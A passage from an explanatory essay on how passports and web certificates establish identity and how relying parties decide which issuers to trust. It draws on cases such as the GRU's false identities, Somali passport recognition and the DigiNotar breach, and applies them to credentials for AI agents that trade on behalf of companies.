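- **Authenticity:** the state named on the passport issued it, and nobody has altered it since.
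- **Truth:** the name, date of birth and nationality are correct.
- **Match:** the bearer is the person in the photograph.
- **Continuity:** the bearer has had this identity all along and is not hiding another one.

An officer can establish only authenticity by verifying the signature. This helps with the match, because the officer knows the state put the photograph there, but someone still has to compare it with the traveller's face. Truth and continuity depend on what the passport office knew and whether it was honest.

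The claims can fail in different combinations.

| Situation | Authentic | True | Match | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refugee carries a forged passport in his own name | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A lookalike travels on a stolen passport | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A thief fills in a stolen blank with an invented name | No | No | Yes | No |
| A passport office issues a passport in a false name | Yes | No | Yes | No |
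| A woman travels under a name she has legally changed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The refugee's passport fails the only test a signature provides, which is whether the government issued it, even though everything printed in it is correct. A government may have refused him a genuine one. The woman in the last case may be hiding a conviction or hiding from a violent husband, so a relying party does not always have a good reason to ask about continuity.

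A genuine passport in a false name could come from a weak, corrupt or hostile issuer, and an officer can't tell which from the passport alone.

### Passports for people who did not exist

Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, has used genuine passports in invented names for years. In 2018 Britain suspected two men who had travelled as "Alexander Petrov" and "Ruslan Boshirov" of poisoning the former Russian officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. The investigative group Bellingcat and the Russian news site The Insider obtained the men's files from the Russian passport database. Bellingcat's *Skripal Suspects Confirmed as GRU Operatives* reports that there was no record of Petrov before his domestic passport was issued in 2009, or of Boshirov before his was issued in 2010. Both files had secrecy markings and a stamp with a defence ministry telephone number.

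The numbers of their international passports were also close, with only three others between them. Bellingcat compared them with the passport of a known GRU officer who had travelled as "Eduard Shirokov". Shirokov's number was only 26 higher than Petrov's, even though Shirokov got his passport in August 2016 and Petrov was already using his in April. An ordinary passport office would have issued far more than 26 passports in that time, which suggests that these came from a small office serving a select group.

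Border officers had little chance of noticing any of this, because they saw one passport at a time and had no access to the Russian files. The two men landed at Gatwick on the same day in March 2018, so Britain had both passport numbers, but friends or relatives who apply together may also get close numbers. By then Petrov had been travelling to the Netherlands, France, Switzerland and Britain for almost two years. Russia has belonged to ICAO's directory since 2012, but a valid Russian signature on a chip would have proved only that Russia had issued the passport, which was true.

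Russia prepared another false identity within weeks. In August 2019 a man travelling as "Vadim Sokolov" was arrested in Berlin for the murder of Zelimkhan Khangoshvili. According to Bellingcat's *New Evidence Links Russian State to Berlin Assassination*, Sokolov received an international passport without a biometric chip on 18 July, got his first tax number on 23 July, at the age of 49, and applied for a visa at the French consulate on 29 July. For the visa he also needed proof of a job, a bank statement and travel insurance. The tax record gave the number of a domestic passport from 2015. When Bellingcat entered these details in the Russian state's online checking tool, it confirmed they were valid.

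Older data showed that Sokolov's identity was false. The 2015 passport did not appear in copies of a database of Moscow residents from 2016 and 2018, which had leaked before the identity was needed. The Russian state could add him to its live records but could not change copies that other people already had. (The public logs that browsers use to detect false web certificates are designed around the same principle.) A reporter also visited the address in Sokolov's tax file and found a man in his eighties who had never heard of him.

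A supplier or border officer cannot run an investigation like this for each passport, and much of the evidence came from leaks and confidential sources. Bellingcat's sources also found that Russian authorities began to block access to sensitive passport files after the Skripal reports.

An issuer that takes more time can build a real history behind a false identity. The Insider's *The enemy within* describes a GRU officer who became "Ivan Zhikharev", a well-drilling geologist with matching state pension records. He volunteered for human rights groups in Moscow and later attended meetings of the exiled opposition in Lithuania. The organisers required two letters of reference, which his fellow activists apparently wrote willingly. Lithuania and France gave him visas. When French authorities named him as a GRU officer in 2022, they thought the invented name was his real one. By then, a check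 for missing records would have found years of employment, travel and friendships under the false name.

### Stolen blanks, false papers and sold identities

Other false passports are not part of any state plan. During the Syrian civil war, Islamic State captured government offices that held stocks of blank passports. A stolen blank has the right paper, printing and serial number, so anyone with suitable equipment can add a name and photograph to make a passport that passes visual inspection.

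A chip would stop a thief from using a stolen blank passport if the border checked it, because the thief has the booklet but not the signer's private key. If the passport has no chip, the serial number is the best clue, but it helps only if the government knows which booklets it lost and tells other countries. A government that has lost control of a province may not know. If the thieves took booklets from a partly issued batch, honest people with passports from that batch also come under suspicion.

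An applicant who uses false supporting papers, by contrast, gets a passport with a real signature. Britain's passport service estimated that it issued genuine passports for roughly 10,000 fraudulent applications in a year. No border check on the document could have detected the fraud. The service had a better chance because it could compare applications with death records or look for one face under two names. Foreign border officials don't have the information needed for either check.

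The South African passports that officials sold combined one person's fingerprints with another's photograph. A border officer who compared faces would have found a match, because the buyer had supplied the photograph. Comparing the traveller's fingerprints with those in the official file would have exposed the fraud. The investigators could also trace the payments.

The chair of ICAO's air transport committee said at the opening of the November 2025 meeting that the integrity of a state's passport-issuing system is "just as vital" as the new digital credentials and automated checks.

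### Interpol's list of lost and stolen documents

Interpol, the international police organisation, runs a database that lets a border officer check a passport's number within seconds. According to *SLTD database (travel and identity documents)*, it holds about 138 million records of documents reported as lost, stolen, revoked or invalid, including stolen blank documents. In 2023 officials searched it 3.6 billion times and got 232,423 matches, about one in 15,500 searches.

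The database works well for a passport stolen from a tourist, even if the thief resembles the photograph, as long as the tourist reports the theft and the government passes the report on. It also works for stolen blank passports if their theft is reported and shared. A match does not prove a crime, though, because people sometimes find a passport they have reported lost and try to travel on it, and border officers will seize it.

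The database cannot catch a passport that nobody has reported, and only the issuing country can report one. That rule prevents one state from cancelling another's passports, but it also means the database offers no protection against a hostile issuer. Britain could not have entered Petrov's passport even after identifying him, and Russia had no reason to. In the Syrian case, the reports had to come from the government in Damascus. An issuer can also abuse its control over the entries, and Red Notice Monitor's *INTERPOL should take a more robust approach to protecting human rights* (2023) accuses Turkey of listing the valid passports of dissidents.

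For years, officers at many borders did not search the database at all. In March 2014, two Iranian men used stolen passports to board Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which then disappeared. Fewer than ten countries were searching the database systematically at the time, Interpol's secretary general said in Digital Journal's *Interpol reports low use of stolen passport database*. Officers who have to decide each time whether to search usually do not. Searches have since increased greatly, it seems mainly because computers now make them automatically. Mongolia made 182 searches of Interpol's data in 2023, with one match. After Mongolia connected its border systems, Interpol recorded 3.1 million searches and 22 matches there by 1 July 2025.

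### What the chips have achieved

A defender of chip passports could fairly object that spies are rare and that most document fraud used to be much cruder. Argentina's paper lists what criminals can do where borders don't verify signatures: forge a whole passport, change the photograph or details in a real one, or tamper with the data on the chip. Once a border does verify them, each of these requires the state's private key. Forgers who once needed only skills that any good printer could learn now have to steal from a government or get help from someone inside it.

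This is a large gain, but it is hard to measure. Border officers who start checking chips find forgeries they used to miss, so recorded cases may rise even as forgery falls. The gain is also incomplete because a forger can instead imitate a passport without a chip, and ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool* notes that many states still have valid ones in circulation.

Some forgers will instead apply for genuine passports under false names, which raises *s*, the share of impostors among a passport office's applicants. But an impostor who applies in person takes risks that a forger avoids. He must deal with an official and leave a photograph in the state's files, where a later search may find it. If he bribes someone, that person may confess. The chips are therefore worth having even if every forger tries to switch, although they make the quality of the passport office matter more.

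The signature also makes it hard for a state to disown a passport. If a spy is caught with a crude forgery, his government can blame criminals. Bellingcat suspected the Russian state in the Berlin case because the passport was valid even though no such person as Sokolov existed. A signed chip would have made that inference stronger, since only someone with Russia's key could have signed the chip.

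### The same four claims for an agent

The pump manufacturer can separate the trader's credential into the same four claims. The credential is authentic if the issuer's signature verifies, and true if the register recorded the right company and directors. The agent matches the credential if it can sign a fresh random number with the credential's private key, as a passport chip does in active authentication. Continuity holds if the company is the business whose trading history it presents, rather than an empty company that someone bought last month for its name.

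The match is weaker for an agent than for a traveller. A passport chip is built to keep its key from being copied, and the officer can look at the traveller's face. An agent has no face to check, and its key may be an ordinary file on a server, which a thief can copy. The trader could keep the key in tamper-resistant hardware, which makes copying much harder, but a thief who takes over the agent's software can still use the hardware to sign his own orders.

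With a signed credential, the manufacturer has to judge the issuer rather than whether a stranger's papers are real. This is usually easier, because there are far fewer company registers than companies, and other firms will have dealt with the same register. But the manufacturer still has to trust someone, and a mistake now does more damage. It may lose forty pumps by wrongly trusting one trader, but if it wrongly trusts a register, its software will accept every false company whose credential the register signs, as fast as agents place orders.

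The manufacturer should also keep the credential with the signed order. If the company turns out to be fictitious, the issuer cannot plausibly call the credential a forgery without admitting that it lost control of its key. The manufacturer can show the evidence to a court, if one has power over the issuer, or to other suppliers, who can stop accepting that issuer's credentials.

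## Who decides which issuers are recognised

Recognition is a relying party's decision to accept credentials from a given issuer. For example, a supplier that stops accepting a register's credentials has stopped recognising that register. Recognition is separate from verification. Everyone who verifies a signature with the right key gets the same result, but one relying party may accept a valid signature that another refuses.

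In its reply to a European Migration Network survey, *Ad-Hoc Query on recognition of identification documents issued by Somalia nationals* (2014), the Netherlands reported that its experts could tell whether Somali identity documents issued after 2007 were genuine. It did not accept even genuine ones as proof of identity, because Somalia had no recognised central government. A genuine document could still count in the holder's favour when officials judged whether the person's account was credible.

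The pump manufacturer could decide for itself whether to recognise each register, or leave those decisions to whoever maintains its software. Each government decides which other countries' passports to accept, while most web users rely on lists of recognised issuers kept by a few browser makers.

### A common table of separate decisions

EU countries share an external border but have never agreed on which passports to accept. The European Commission, with the member states' help, compiles their separate decisions into a table (Council of the EU, *Recognised travel documents*). The 2011 law governing the table leaves recognition to each state (*Subject matter and scope*). In the table, green means that a state recognises a document, red that it does not, and yellow that it has taken no position (Belgian Immigration Office, *List of recognised travel documents*). The part on non-EU countries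 covers decisions notified up to 15 April 2026 (Norwegian immigration directorate, UDI, *Annex 05 Table of recognition of travel documents*).

The Commission also lists known "fantasy" and "camouflage" passports, such as those in the name of a country that does not exist. States are not supposed to decide whether to recognise these, since there is no issuer to judge.

### Somali passports

Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991. An official told the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada that Canada refused Somali passports because blank ones had circulated freely and nobody knew who controlled their issue. The Government of Canada's *Operational Bulletin 190* (2010) ruled out "any passport purporting to have been issued by Somalia". It also ruled out South Africa's temporary passports and Venezuela's provisional ones, but not either country's ordinary passports. Canada was still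 refusing Somali passports in 2017, according to the Board's *Responses to Information Requests*.

European governments disagreed in 2014 about whether to accept the same passports. France, Italy and Lithuania accepted them, while Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Luxembourg and the Netherlands did not. Estonia accepted those issued after 1 February 2007.

Several countries have since recognised some Somali passports. UDI told Somalis in Norway that it would accept passports issued after 1 January 2014 in the Benadir region, which includes the capital, or at a Somali embassy. Sweden began accepting diplomatic passports in January 2020 if they have a chip and date from 2014 or later, but it accepts no other Somali passports, according to the Embassy of Sweden in Nairobi. Germany recognised diplomatic passports in 2025, according to Somalia's Immigration and Citizenship Agency (*Germany Recognises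 the Somali Diplomatic Passport*, 2025). It had previously accepted them only from holders who were leaving the country, according to Hiiraan Online (*Germany officially recognizes Somali diplomatic passport*).

Recognising an issuer can also burden the people who then have to use it. Once Norway accepted some Somali passports, it stopped giving travel documents to Somalis without refugee status. They had to get a Somali passport instead, and the nearest embassies were in Rome and Brussels.

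### Afghan passports

The Taliban took power in Afghanistan in August 2021. Russia recognised their government in July 2025, and is the first and only country to do so, according to the EUAA, the EU's asylum agency. But other countries still have to deal with Afghans who need passports, and two sets of officials have claimed the right to issue them. ABC News' *The Taliban disavows some Afghan diplomatic missions abroad* reported that in July 2024 the Taliban announced they would not honour passports from many embassies still run by the former government's diplomats, including those in London and Berlin. A foreign border officer could then accept an Afghan's passport even though the Taliban rejected it.

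Germany has since decided not to recognise Afghan passports whose validity was extended on or after 1 August 2026, according to Afghanistan International's *Germany To Stop Recognising Extended Afghan Passports From August* (2026). It still accepts earlier extensions, and Afghans can still apply for new passports. The interior ministry cited ICAO's recommendations and denied that the rule was connected to the Taliban-appointed diplomats in Germany or to its plans to deport Afghans. Recognised refugees do not have to approach an Afghan mission. Others may receive a German travel document if the local authority agrees that they cannot reasonably be expected to go to one.

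A state can therefore rely on an authority's passports without accepting that authority as a government. But this distinction is hard to keep out of politics. The EU does not recognise the Taliban government, but DW reported in June 2026 that the two sides were discussing deportations. The Taliban offered to cooperate in return for control of Afghan consulates in Europe, according to The Parliament Magazine's *The EU's pragmatic turn toward the Taliban* (2026). That control would also let the Taliban decide who gets a passport there.

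### Passports from occupied territory

The EU has replaced national decisions with a common refusal for one group of passports. EU Monitor's *Decision 2022/2512* (2022) gives the text of the law, which has been in force since 22 December 2022 and has no end date. The law covers Russian travel documents issued in occupied parts of Ukraine or breakaway parts of Georgia, or to people living there, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)662* (2022). Member states may not accept these documents for visas or for crossing the EU's external borders. The European Parliament approved the law by 531 votes to 7 (*Non-recognition of Russian travel documents issued in occupied foreign regions*, European Parliament, 2022). A summary on Parltrack mentions exemptions for people who were minors or legally incapable when they got the passport. People fleeing the war can still enter on humanitarian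 grounds.

The objection is that Russia has no authority to issue passports in these places, even if every name in them is correct. If Russia signs these passports with the same keys as its others, a border officer can't tell them apart by verifying the chip. The officer needs to know where the passport was issued or where the holder lived.

### Root lists on the web

A certificate authority issues a website's certificate, which links the site's domain name to a public key. Each browser has a root list of the issuers it accepts by default. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft maintain the most important root lists.

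Google adds issuers to Chrome's list or removes them "at its sole discretion", according to the Chrome Root Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). It normally updates the list about once a quarter, and most copies of Chrome receive each update automatically within 24 hours. By contrast, a foreign ministry that changes whether it recognises a passport has to tell every consulate and border post.

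In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary by default. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Google, 2025) states that an issuer's value to Chrome users must exceed the risk of keeping it on the browser's list of trusted issuers. Google attributed the decision to compliance failures, broken promises to improve, and a lack of measurable progress after public incident reports. It did not accuse either company of issuing a false certificate.

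Google limited the damage with a cut-off date. Chrome kept accepting certificates logged by 31 July 2025 until they expired, which gave website owners two months' notice to find another issuer. An organisation that still needed the old issuer could set its own computers to trust it. The cut-off was based on a public log's timestamp rather than the date written in the certificate, so neither issuer could get round it by backdating.

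Removals are often routine. In *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*, Wilson (2026) announced that Mozilla would remove 14 root certificates entirely, some because of their age and others at the issuer's request. Mozilla named no replacement for 12 of them, so any website still depending on one of those 12 had to move to another root. Mozilla also stopped accepting some roots for email but kept them for websites, and did the reverse for others.

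### China, Kazakhstan and Russia

Browser makers have also had to judge government-backed issuers. In March 2015 Google discovered false certificates for several of its own domains, issued by an Egyptian company called MCS Holdings. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs China's .cn domain, had given MCS the power to issue certificates, which also let it impersonate any website. CNNIC said that MCS had agreed to use this power only for domains it had registered, but MCS had put the key in a device that intercepted traffic on its own network. On the known facts, CNNIC was unreliable rather than hostile. Google and Mozilla still withdrew recognition from it in April, with allowances for certificates it had already issued. Microsoft at first blocked only MCS.

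Kazakhstan tried to get around the root lists. In July 2019, internet providers told customers in the capital to install a government root certificate by hand. On a device with this certificate, the network could present its own certificate for Facebook or Google, decrypt the traffic, read it and pass it on. In August, Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject the certificate even if a user had installed it. When Kazakhstan tried again in December 2020, the three companies and Microsoft blocked the new certificate. Browser makers usually respect users' choices about their own computers, but these users had installed the certificate under pressure from the state.

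Russia set up a national certificate authority in March 2022, after sanctions led foreign issuers to stop serving some Russian organisations. The main Western browsers did not recognise it, but the Russian company Yandex did in its own browser. Russian banks that moved to the new certificates told customers to use a Russian browser or install the state's root certificate themselves. Installing it to reach a bank also gives the Russian state the technical means to impersonate other websites to that customer. Refusing the issuer protected people outside Russia, but many Russians had to choose between accepting that risk and losing online access to their bank.

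### The dispute over Article 45

EU law limits browser makers' discretion. The eIDAS regulation on electronic identification provides for "qualified" website certificates that state the legal identity of a site's owner. Approved companies issue them under the supervision of a national authority. Since an amendment took effect in May 2024, Article 45 has required browsers to recognise these certificates and show the owner's identity to users.

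Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against a late draft. They feared that any member state could get an issuer approved and use it to intercept traffic across the EU, while browser makers would need official permission to remove it. Supporters of the article replied that supervised European companies should not depend on the discretion of a few American firms. The final text lets a browser maker take precautions if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a certificate's integrity. The browser maker must notify the authorities, and if the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, the supervisor will ask the browser maker to end the precautions.

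Google dropped the certificate issuer Netlock over a long record of missed commitments. Such a record may be good evidence that an issuer will fail one day, but it is not yet a breach. If browser makers have to wait for a breach, they can no longer act on that evidence.

As a compromise, European standards let a website present two certificates. An ordinary one, from an issuer on the browser's own root list, secures the connection, and a qualified one gives the owner's legal name. A bad state-approved issuer could then attach a false name to a site but could not intercept its traffic. Agents could use the same division, with one issuer vouching for the agent's key and another for the principal's name, so a supplier could stop recognising one issuer without dropping the other.

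### The case for one list for agents

Someone who wants a common root list for agent credentials could argue as follows:

1. Judging issuers together is cheaper than having every relying party judge them alone.
2. Issuers that fear removal will do their work better.
3. Those who keep the list will be neutral enough to be trusted with it.
4. Relying parties should therefore share one list.

A shared list of recognised issuers saves suppliers a lot of work. If 10,000 suppliers each examined 200 company registers, they would make two million assessments, whereas a shared list needs 200. Most of the suppliers' assessments would also be poor, because few small suppliers could find out how a foreign register checks its filings. But much of the saving comes from sharing the evidence, and suppliers can share evidence and still reach different decisions.

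They have good reason to decide differently. Let *q* be the share of an issuer's credentials that are false, *G* the profit from an honest customer and *L* the loss from a dishonest one. If every false credential leads to a loss and every true one to a profit, accepting the issuer pays when

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, or *q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose the pump manufacturer earns $4,000 on a paid order and loses $16,000 on an unpaid one. It can accept an issuer if fewer than 20% of that issuer's credentials are false. A lender that earns $50 on a loan and risks $5,000 can tolerate only about 1%. The lax office in the earlier example, with about 9% false credentials, is good enough for the manufacturer but not for the lender, so a single list of recognised issuers would not suit both. The Chrome Root Program similarly warns that its own list, designed for secure connections to websites, may not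 suit software with other needs.

The argument that removal disciplines issuers has better support on the web than in travel. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a post on the certificate security blog *Unmitigated Risk*, treats the removal of Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock as accountability in practice. Certificate authorities depend on sales, and their customers can switch to a competitor in days. A company register has no competitor at home, so if foreign suppliers stop accepting its credentials, the traders it registers lose business but its officials keep their jobs.

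American travel bans have put similar pressure on governments, with few results so far. In June 2025 President Trump fully suspended entry for nationals of twelve countries and partly suspended it for seven more (Federal Register, *Restricting the Entry of Foreign Nationals To Protect the United States*, 2025). One stated aim was to make foreign governments cooperate. Six months later, *Restricting and Limiting the Entry of Foreign Nationals* (Federal Register, 2025) described "woeful inadequacies" that remained in most of the countries, and Trump extended the restrictions to 39 countries. Six months is too short to build a civil register, so this is weak evidence about what a decade of pressure could do. The wider ban was still in effect on 1 September 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations, *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*).

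Somalia may have responded to having its passports refused, since some countries now accept the newer ones. But Sweden and Germany began by accepting diplomatic passports, which go to diplomats and senior officials. So the people with the most power to improve the passport office were among the first to escape the refusals.

The neutrality of those who keep a list of recognised issuers depends on their other aims. For five of the twelve countries in the June proclamation (Afghanistan, Libya, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen), Trump's reasons included the lack of a "competent or cooperative" authority to issue passports or civil documents. His stated reason for including Chad was that too many of its visitors had overstayed their visas, which has nothing to do with whether its passports are accurate. Even "competent or cooperative" combines two different faults, because an uncooperative government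 may have a careful passport office.

Browser makers have a narrower aim, which is to protect their own users from false certificates, and they have removed American issuers as well as foreign ones. But Google issues certificates and also decides which competing issuers Chrome will accept. An AI company that kept the list of recognised issuers for agents would have a similar conflict of interest, and a stronger one if it could make rival agents harder to use. Its home government could also order it to remove a country's issuers.

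The argument therefore supports sharing information about issuers, but it does not justify one binding list for every purpose.

### When an honest holder's only issuer is dropped

Refusing an issuer also shuts out everyone who holds a true credential from it. A lender that drops the lax office turns away almost ten honest holders for each impostor. That may still be the right decision for the lender, but its calculation leaves out the honest holders' losses, as does Google's standard if the people harmed are not Chrome users.

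allAfrica's *Somali Passport Costs Student Mustaf Takoy a Scholarship Opportunity in Denmark* describes one such loss. Takoy had a fully funded place on a master's course at the University of Copenhagen, but Denmark refused him a visa because it did not recognise his passport. He could not cure that by producing better papers from the same government. Richer people sometimes can change issuers. The December proclamation warns that someone from a restricted country could buy citizenship elsewhere and apply for an American visa on the new passport.

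People granted protection in Luxembourg needed a national passport to get a residence permit, but officials could not accept a Somali one. They also could not issue Somalis a substitute travel document, because the law required an established identity and officials had no other document to establish it. They reported in a 2014 EMN survey that they had found no solution.

Other countries avoided this by offering a second route. Belgium and Hungary put visas for Somalis on a separate sheet of paper, so they could admit a person without accepting the passport. Belgium used DNA tests to confirm that a child belonged to a family. Germany could exempt a visa applicant from the passport requirement. Each of these measures takes an official's time, whereas a supplier's software will reject the agent unless someone has built an alternative, such as payment in advance.

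### Issuers too large to remove

Threatening to remove an issuer works only if whoever keeps the list of recognised issuers could actually do it. Browsers dropped the Dutch issuer DigiNotar within weeks of its break-in becoming public, and most people outside the Netherlands noticed nothing. Google took more than a year to phase out certificates from Symantec, one of the largest issuers on the web. Even after it came to light that Russia had used genuine passports for its spies, EU countries jointly refused only Russian passports connected with occupied territory. Refusing all Russian passports would have shut out millions of ordinary travellers.

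The register of a major trading country would be in the same position for agents. If its government quietly added false companies for its spies, removing the register from a common list would stop honest trade worth far more than the spies could steal from most suppliers. The government would know this, so the threat of removal would deter it less than it would deter a small issuer. The list may therefore be applied most strictly to countries with the least trade to lose.

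Relying parties can still limit what they accept from an issuer. Most of these limits already exist for passports or websites.

| Limit | Existing example | Possible use with a company register |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Chrome accepts Netlock certificates logged by 31 July 2025 | Accept companies registered before a coup |
| Place | Norway accepts Somali passports from Benadir or an embassy | Refuse entries from a province the government has lost |
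| Type | Sweden accepts only diplomatic passports from Somalia | Accept entries for banks, which a second authority supervises |
| Purpose | Mozilla accepts some roots for websites but not for email | Accept the register for prepaid orders but not for credit |
| Weight | The Netherlands treats Somali papers as evidence, not proof | Ask for a bank reference as well |

Limits by date need an independent record of when entries were made. Chrome has timestamps from public logs, but a supplier that accepts only companies registered before a coup has to trust the new government not to backdate entries. Limits by purpose are harder to evade, because the supplier knows for itself whether it is giving credit.

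### Who could keep a list for agents

Agent credentials will need their own lists of recognised issuers because browsers' existing lists are unsuitable. From 15 March 2027, the Chrome Root Program expects issuers under its listed roots to issue certificates only for website servers. An agent that places an order acts as a visitor to the website, so it needs a different kind of certificate.

ICAO's directory could be a model for distributing keys. Governments that distrust one another can all take part because it does not grade their passport offices. But a similar directory would not grade registers either, so the pump manufacturer could not use it to identify a careless one.

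GLEIF is better placed to gather evidence about company registers, because the organisations that issue its identifiers already consult them in many countries. Those organisations could report how often a register's entries are out of date, or how long it takes to process an application. But GLEIF depends on the registers' cooperation and wants as many companies as possible to adopt its credentials, so it may be reluctant to condemn a register publicly.

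Card networks have more experience acting on such evidence. They already decide which banks may issue cards, and their rules determine who pays for fraud, so a bad decision costs their members money. Their lists of recognised issuers would suit payments, but they would leave out traders without bank accounts and provide little information about a supplier's other risks.

Governments could give a list of recognised issuers legal force and let rejected issuers appeal in court. They would also be tempted to use the list against their rivals, or to shield their own issuers, as critics of Article 45 feared.

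The EU's passport table suggests a workable division of labour. One body could collect evidence on registers and publish it alongside the decisions of banks, marketplaces and insurers, noting where they have taken no position. Each bank, marketplace or insurer would keep its own list, suited to its own risks, and a small supplier could adopt the list of an insurer that covers its unpaid invoices. The insurer would have reason to weigh both kinds of mistake, since it would lose money if it accepted a bad register and lose customers if it refused a good one. It would still have little reason to help a trader whose country brings it hardly any business.

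## Detecting and limiting a bad issuer: experience from web certificates

An insurer or marketplace that keeps a list of recognised issuers has to find out when one becomes unreliable or hostile, and limit the damage until then. Browser makers have worked on both problems since 2011, when someone used a false certificate from a small Dutch company to impersonate Google to people in Iran.

### Why one bad issuer endangered every website

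The issuer of a web certificate vouches only that the holder of the certificate's public key controls its domain name, and most web certificates contain no legal name. To get a certificate for `trader.example`, the trader's software asks an issuer, which replies with a random code. The software puts the code on the website or in the domain's records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. If the issuer finds the code there, it signs the certificate.

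When someone visits a site, the browser checks that the certificate names the right domain and that the signature leads back to an issuer on its root list. It doesn't check whether the site's owner ever dealt with that issuer. Jxck (2026) explains in *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか* that whoever has the private key of one root issuer can make certificates for every domain in the world.

Passports don't have this weakness. A border system checks a French passport with France's key, so a corrupt office in another country cannot sign one. On the web, a site owner who chose a careful issuer was still exposed to all the others. If a browser accepted 100 issuers, and each had an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be

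1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar issued certificates for websites, legal signatures and Dutch government services. The security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in, and its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), gives the fullest account.

On 17 June 2011 one or more intruders broke into DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software with known flaws. By 1 July they had tunnelled through to the certificate servers, which had no direct connection to the internet. They created their first false certificate on 10 July and had made at least 531 by 20 July, for names that included Google, Facebook, Skype and the CIA.

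DigiNotar kept its signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware inside a room with a hand scanner. This didn't help, because while a key was active, the hardware signed what DigiNotar's servers sent it. The intruder controlled those servers, so he didn't need to copy a key.

DigiNotar discovered false certificates on 19 July, after staff repaired an automatic test that compared the certificates issued with the office's records. Over the next eight days it revoked those it could find and hired a security firm. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the intrusion, and it made no public announcement.

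But the intruder had deleted records, and DigiNotar did not know about a certificate that covered every web address ending in google.com. On 4 August someone began using it on a large scale to intercept traffic meant for Google. The victims' browsers checked the certificate's validity with DigiNotar's status server. Under the standard of the time, the server could return "good" for any serial number that DigiNotar had not revoked, even one missing from its records. It returned "good" for this certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 IP addresses. About 95% of the addresses were in Iran. A sample of the rest consisted mainly of proxies and similar relays, which people in Iran may also have been using. The number of victims is uncertain because several people can share an address and one person can use several.

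A Gmail user in Iran exposed the attack on 28 August by posting Chrome's warning message on a Google support forum. Chrome had an extra built-in check for Google's certificates, so it detected the wrong issuer. DigiNotar revoked the certificate at 19:09 Dutch time on 29 August, 50 days after the intruder made it.

Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), dates this revocation to both 29 July and 29 August. The August date is correct, because the status server's log shows "good" answers until that evening. The interim report also gives the Iranian share of addresses as above 99%, and *DigiNotar audit* (Frantzen, 2011) repeats that figure. The final report revises it to 95%.

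On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still trusted the company then stopped doing so. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

Nobody could separate DigiNotar's genuine certificates from the false ones to keep the genuine ones valid. The company kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, so a log that showed no false certificates could not be trusted. Hoogstraaten and colleagues add that the intruder may have been able to copy the serial number and dates of a genuine certificate into a false one. Revoking the false certificate by its serial number would then have revoked the genuine one too.

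Google would have recognised the false certificate at once, but it could not see what DigiNotar signed. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed after the attack, lets domain owners see the certificates issued for their domains.

### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs of web certificates. agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, by the developer of a log-monitoring service, outlines the process, which runs as follows:

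1. The issuer draws up a "precertificate". It has the contents of the planned certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The issuer submits the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the entry within a set time, traditionally 24 hours.
4. The issuer puts these promises into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
5. The visitor's browser checks the promises as well as the issuer's signature. If the promises are missing or invalid, it refuses the connection.
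6. Domain owners, or monitoring services that work for them, read the logs and look for certificates that the owners did not request.

The fifth step makes the system hard to avoid. Browsers that enforce logging reject certificates that are missing from the logs, so an attacker has to log a false certificate to get it past them, and the domain's owner can then find it. The same rule applies to honest issuers. In one week, agwa.name detected 16 issuers that had made mistakes while moving to a new type of log, and browsers rejected the resulting certificates.

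A log arranges its entries in a hash tree so that it cannot later remove one without anyone noticing. Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D. It computes a hash of each, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, the root of the tree. The log signs the root and publishes it.

Real logs use hashes of 256 bits. For illustration, let each certificate have a small number as its hash, and let the rule for combining two hashes be

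H(*x*, *y*) = the remainder when 31*x* + 17*y* is divided by 101

| Part of the tree | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of A, B, C, D | given | 12, 45, 70, 10 |
| A and B combined | H(12, 45) | 26 |
| C and D combined | H(70, 10) | 17 |
| Root | H(26, 17) | 85 |

To prove that certificate C is in the tree, the log supplies only two numbers, the hash of D (10) and the combined hash of A and B (26). A verifier hashes C to get 70, computes H(70, 10) = 17 and then H(26, 17) = 85, and compares the result with the published root. If the log had replaced C with a certificate whose hash was 71, the same steps would give 6 instead of 85.

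This toy rule would be easy to cheat, but real logs use a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows how to find a second input that produces the same one. The proof also stays short as the log grows, because doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a billion certificates, the proof needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

A similar proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. A dishonest log operator could still keep two trees and show the false certificate only to its victim. To catch this, people in different places have to compare the roots they receive. Browsers usually check only the signed promise when they open a page, so they rely on others to check whether log operators keep their promises.

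### How quickly the logs have exposed false certificates

In late September 2026, attackers took over the systems that run the domain endings of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). They changed DNS records, passed the issuers' checks and received certificates for domains belonging to Google and other organisations. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) states that there is no reason to think the issuers did anything wrong. The issuers looked for the verification code in the right place, which the attackers controlled.

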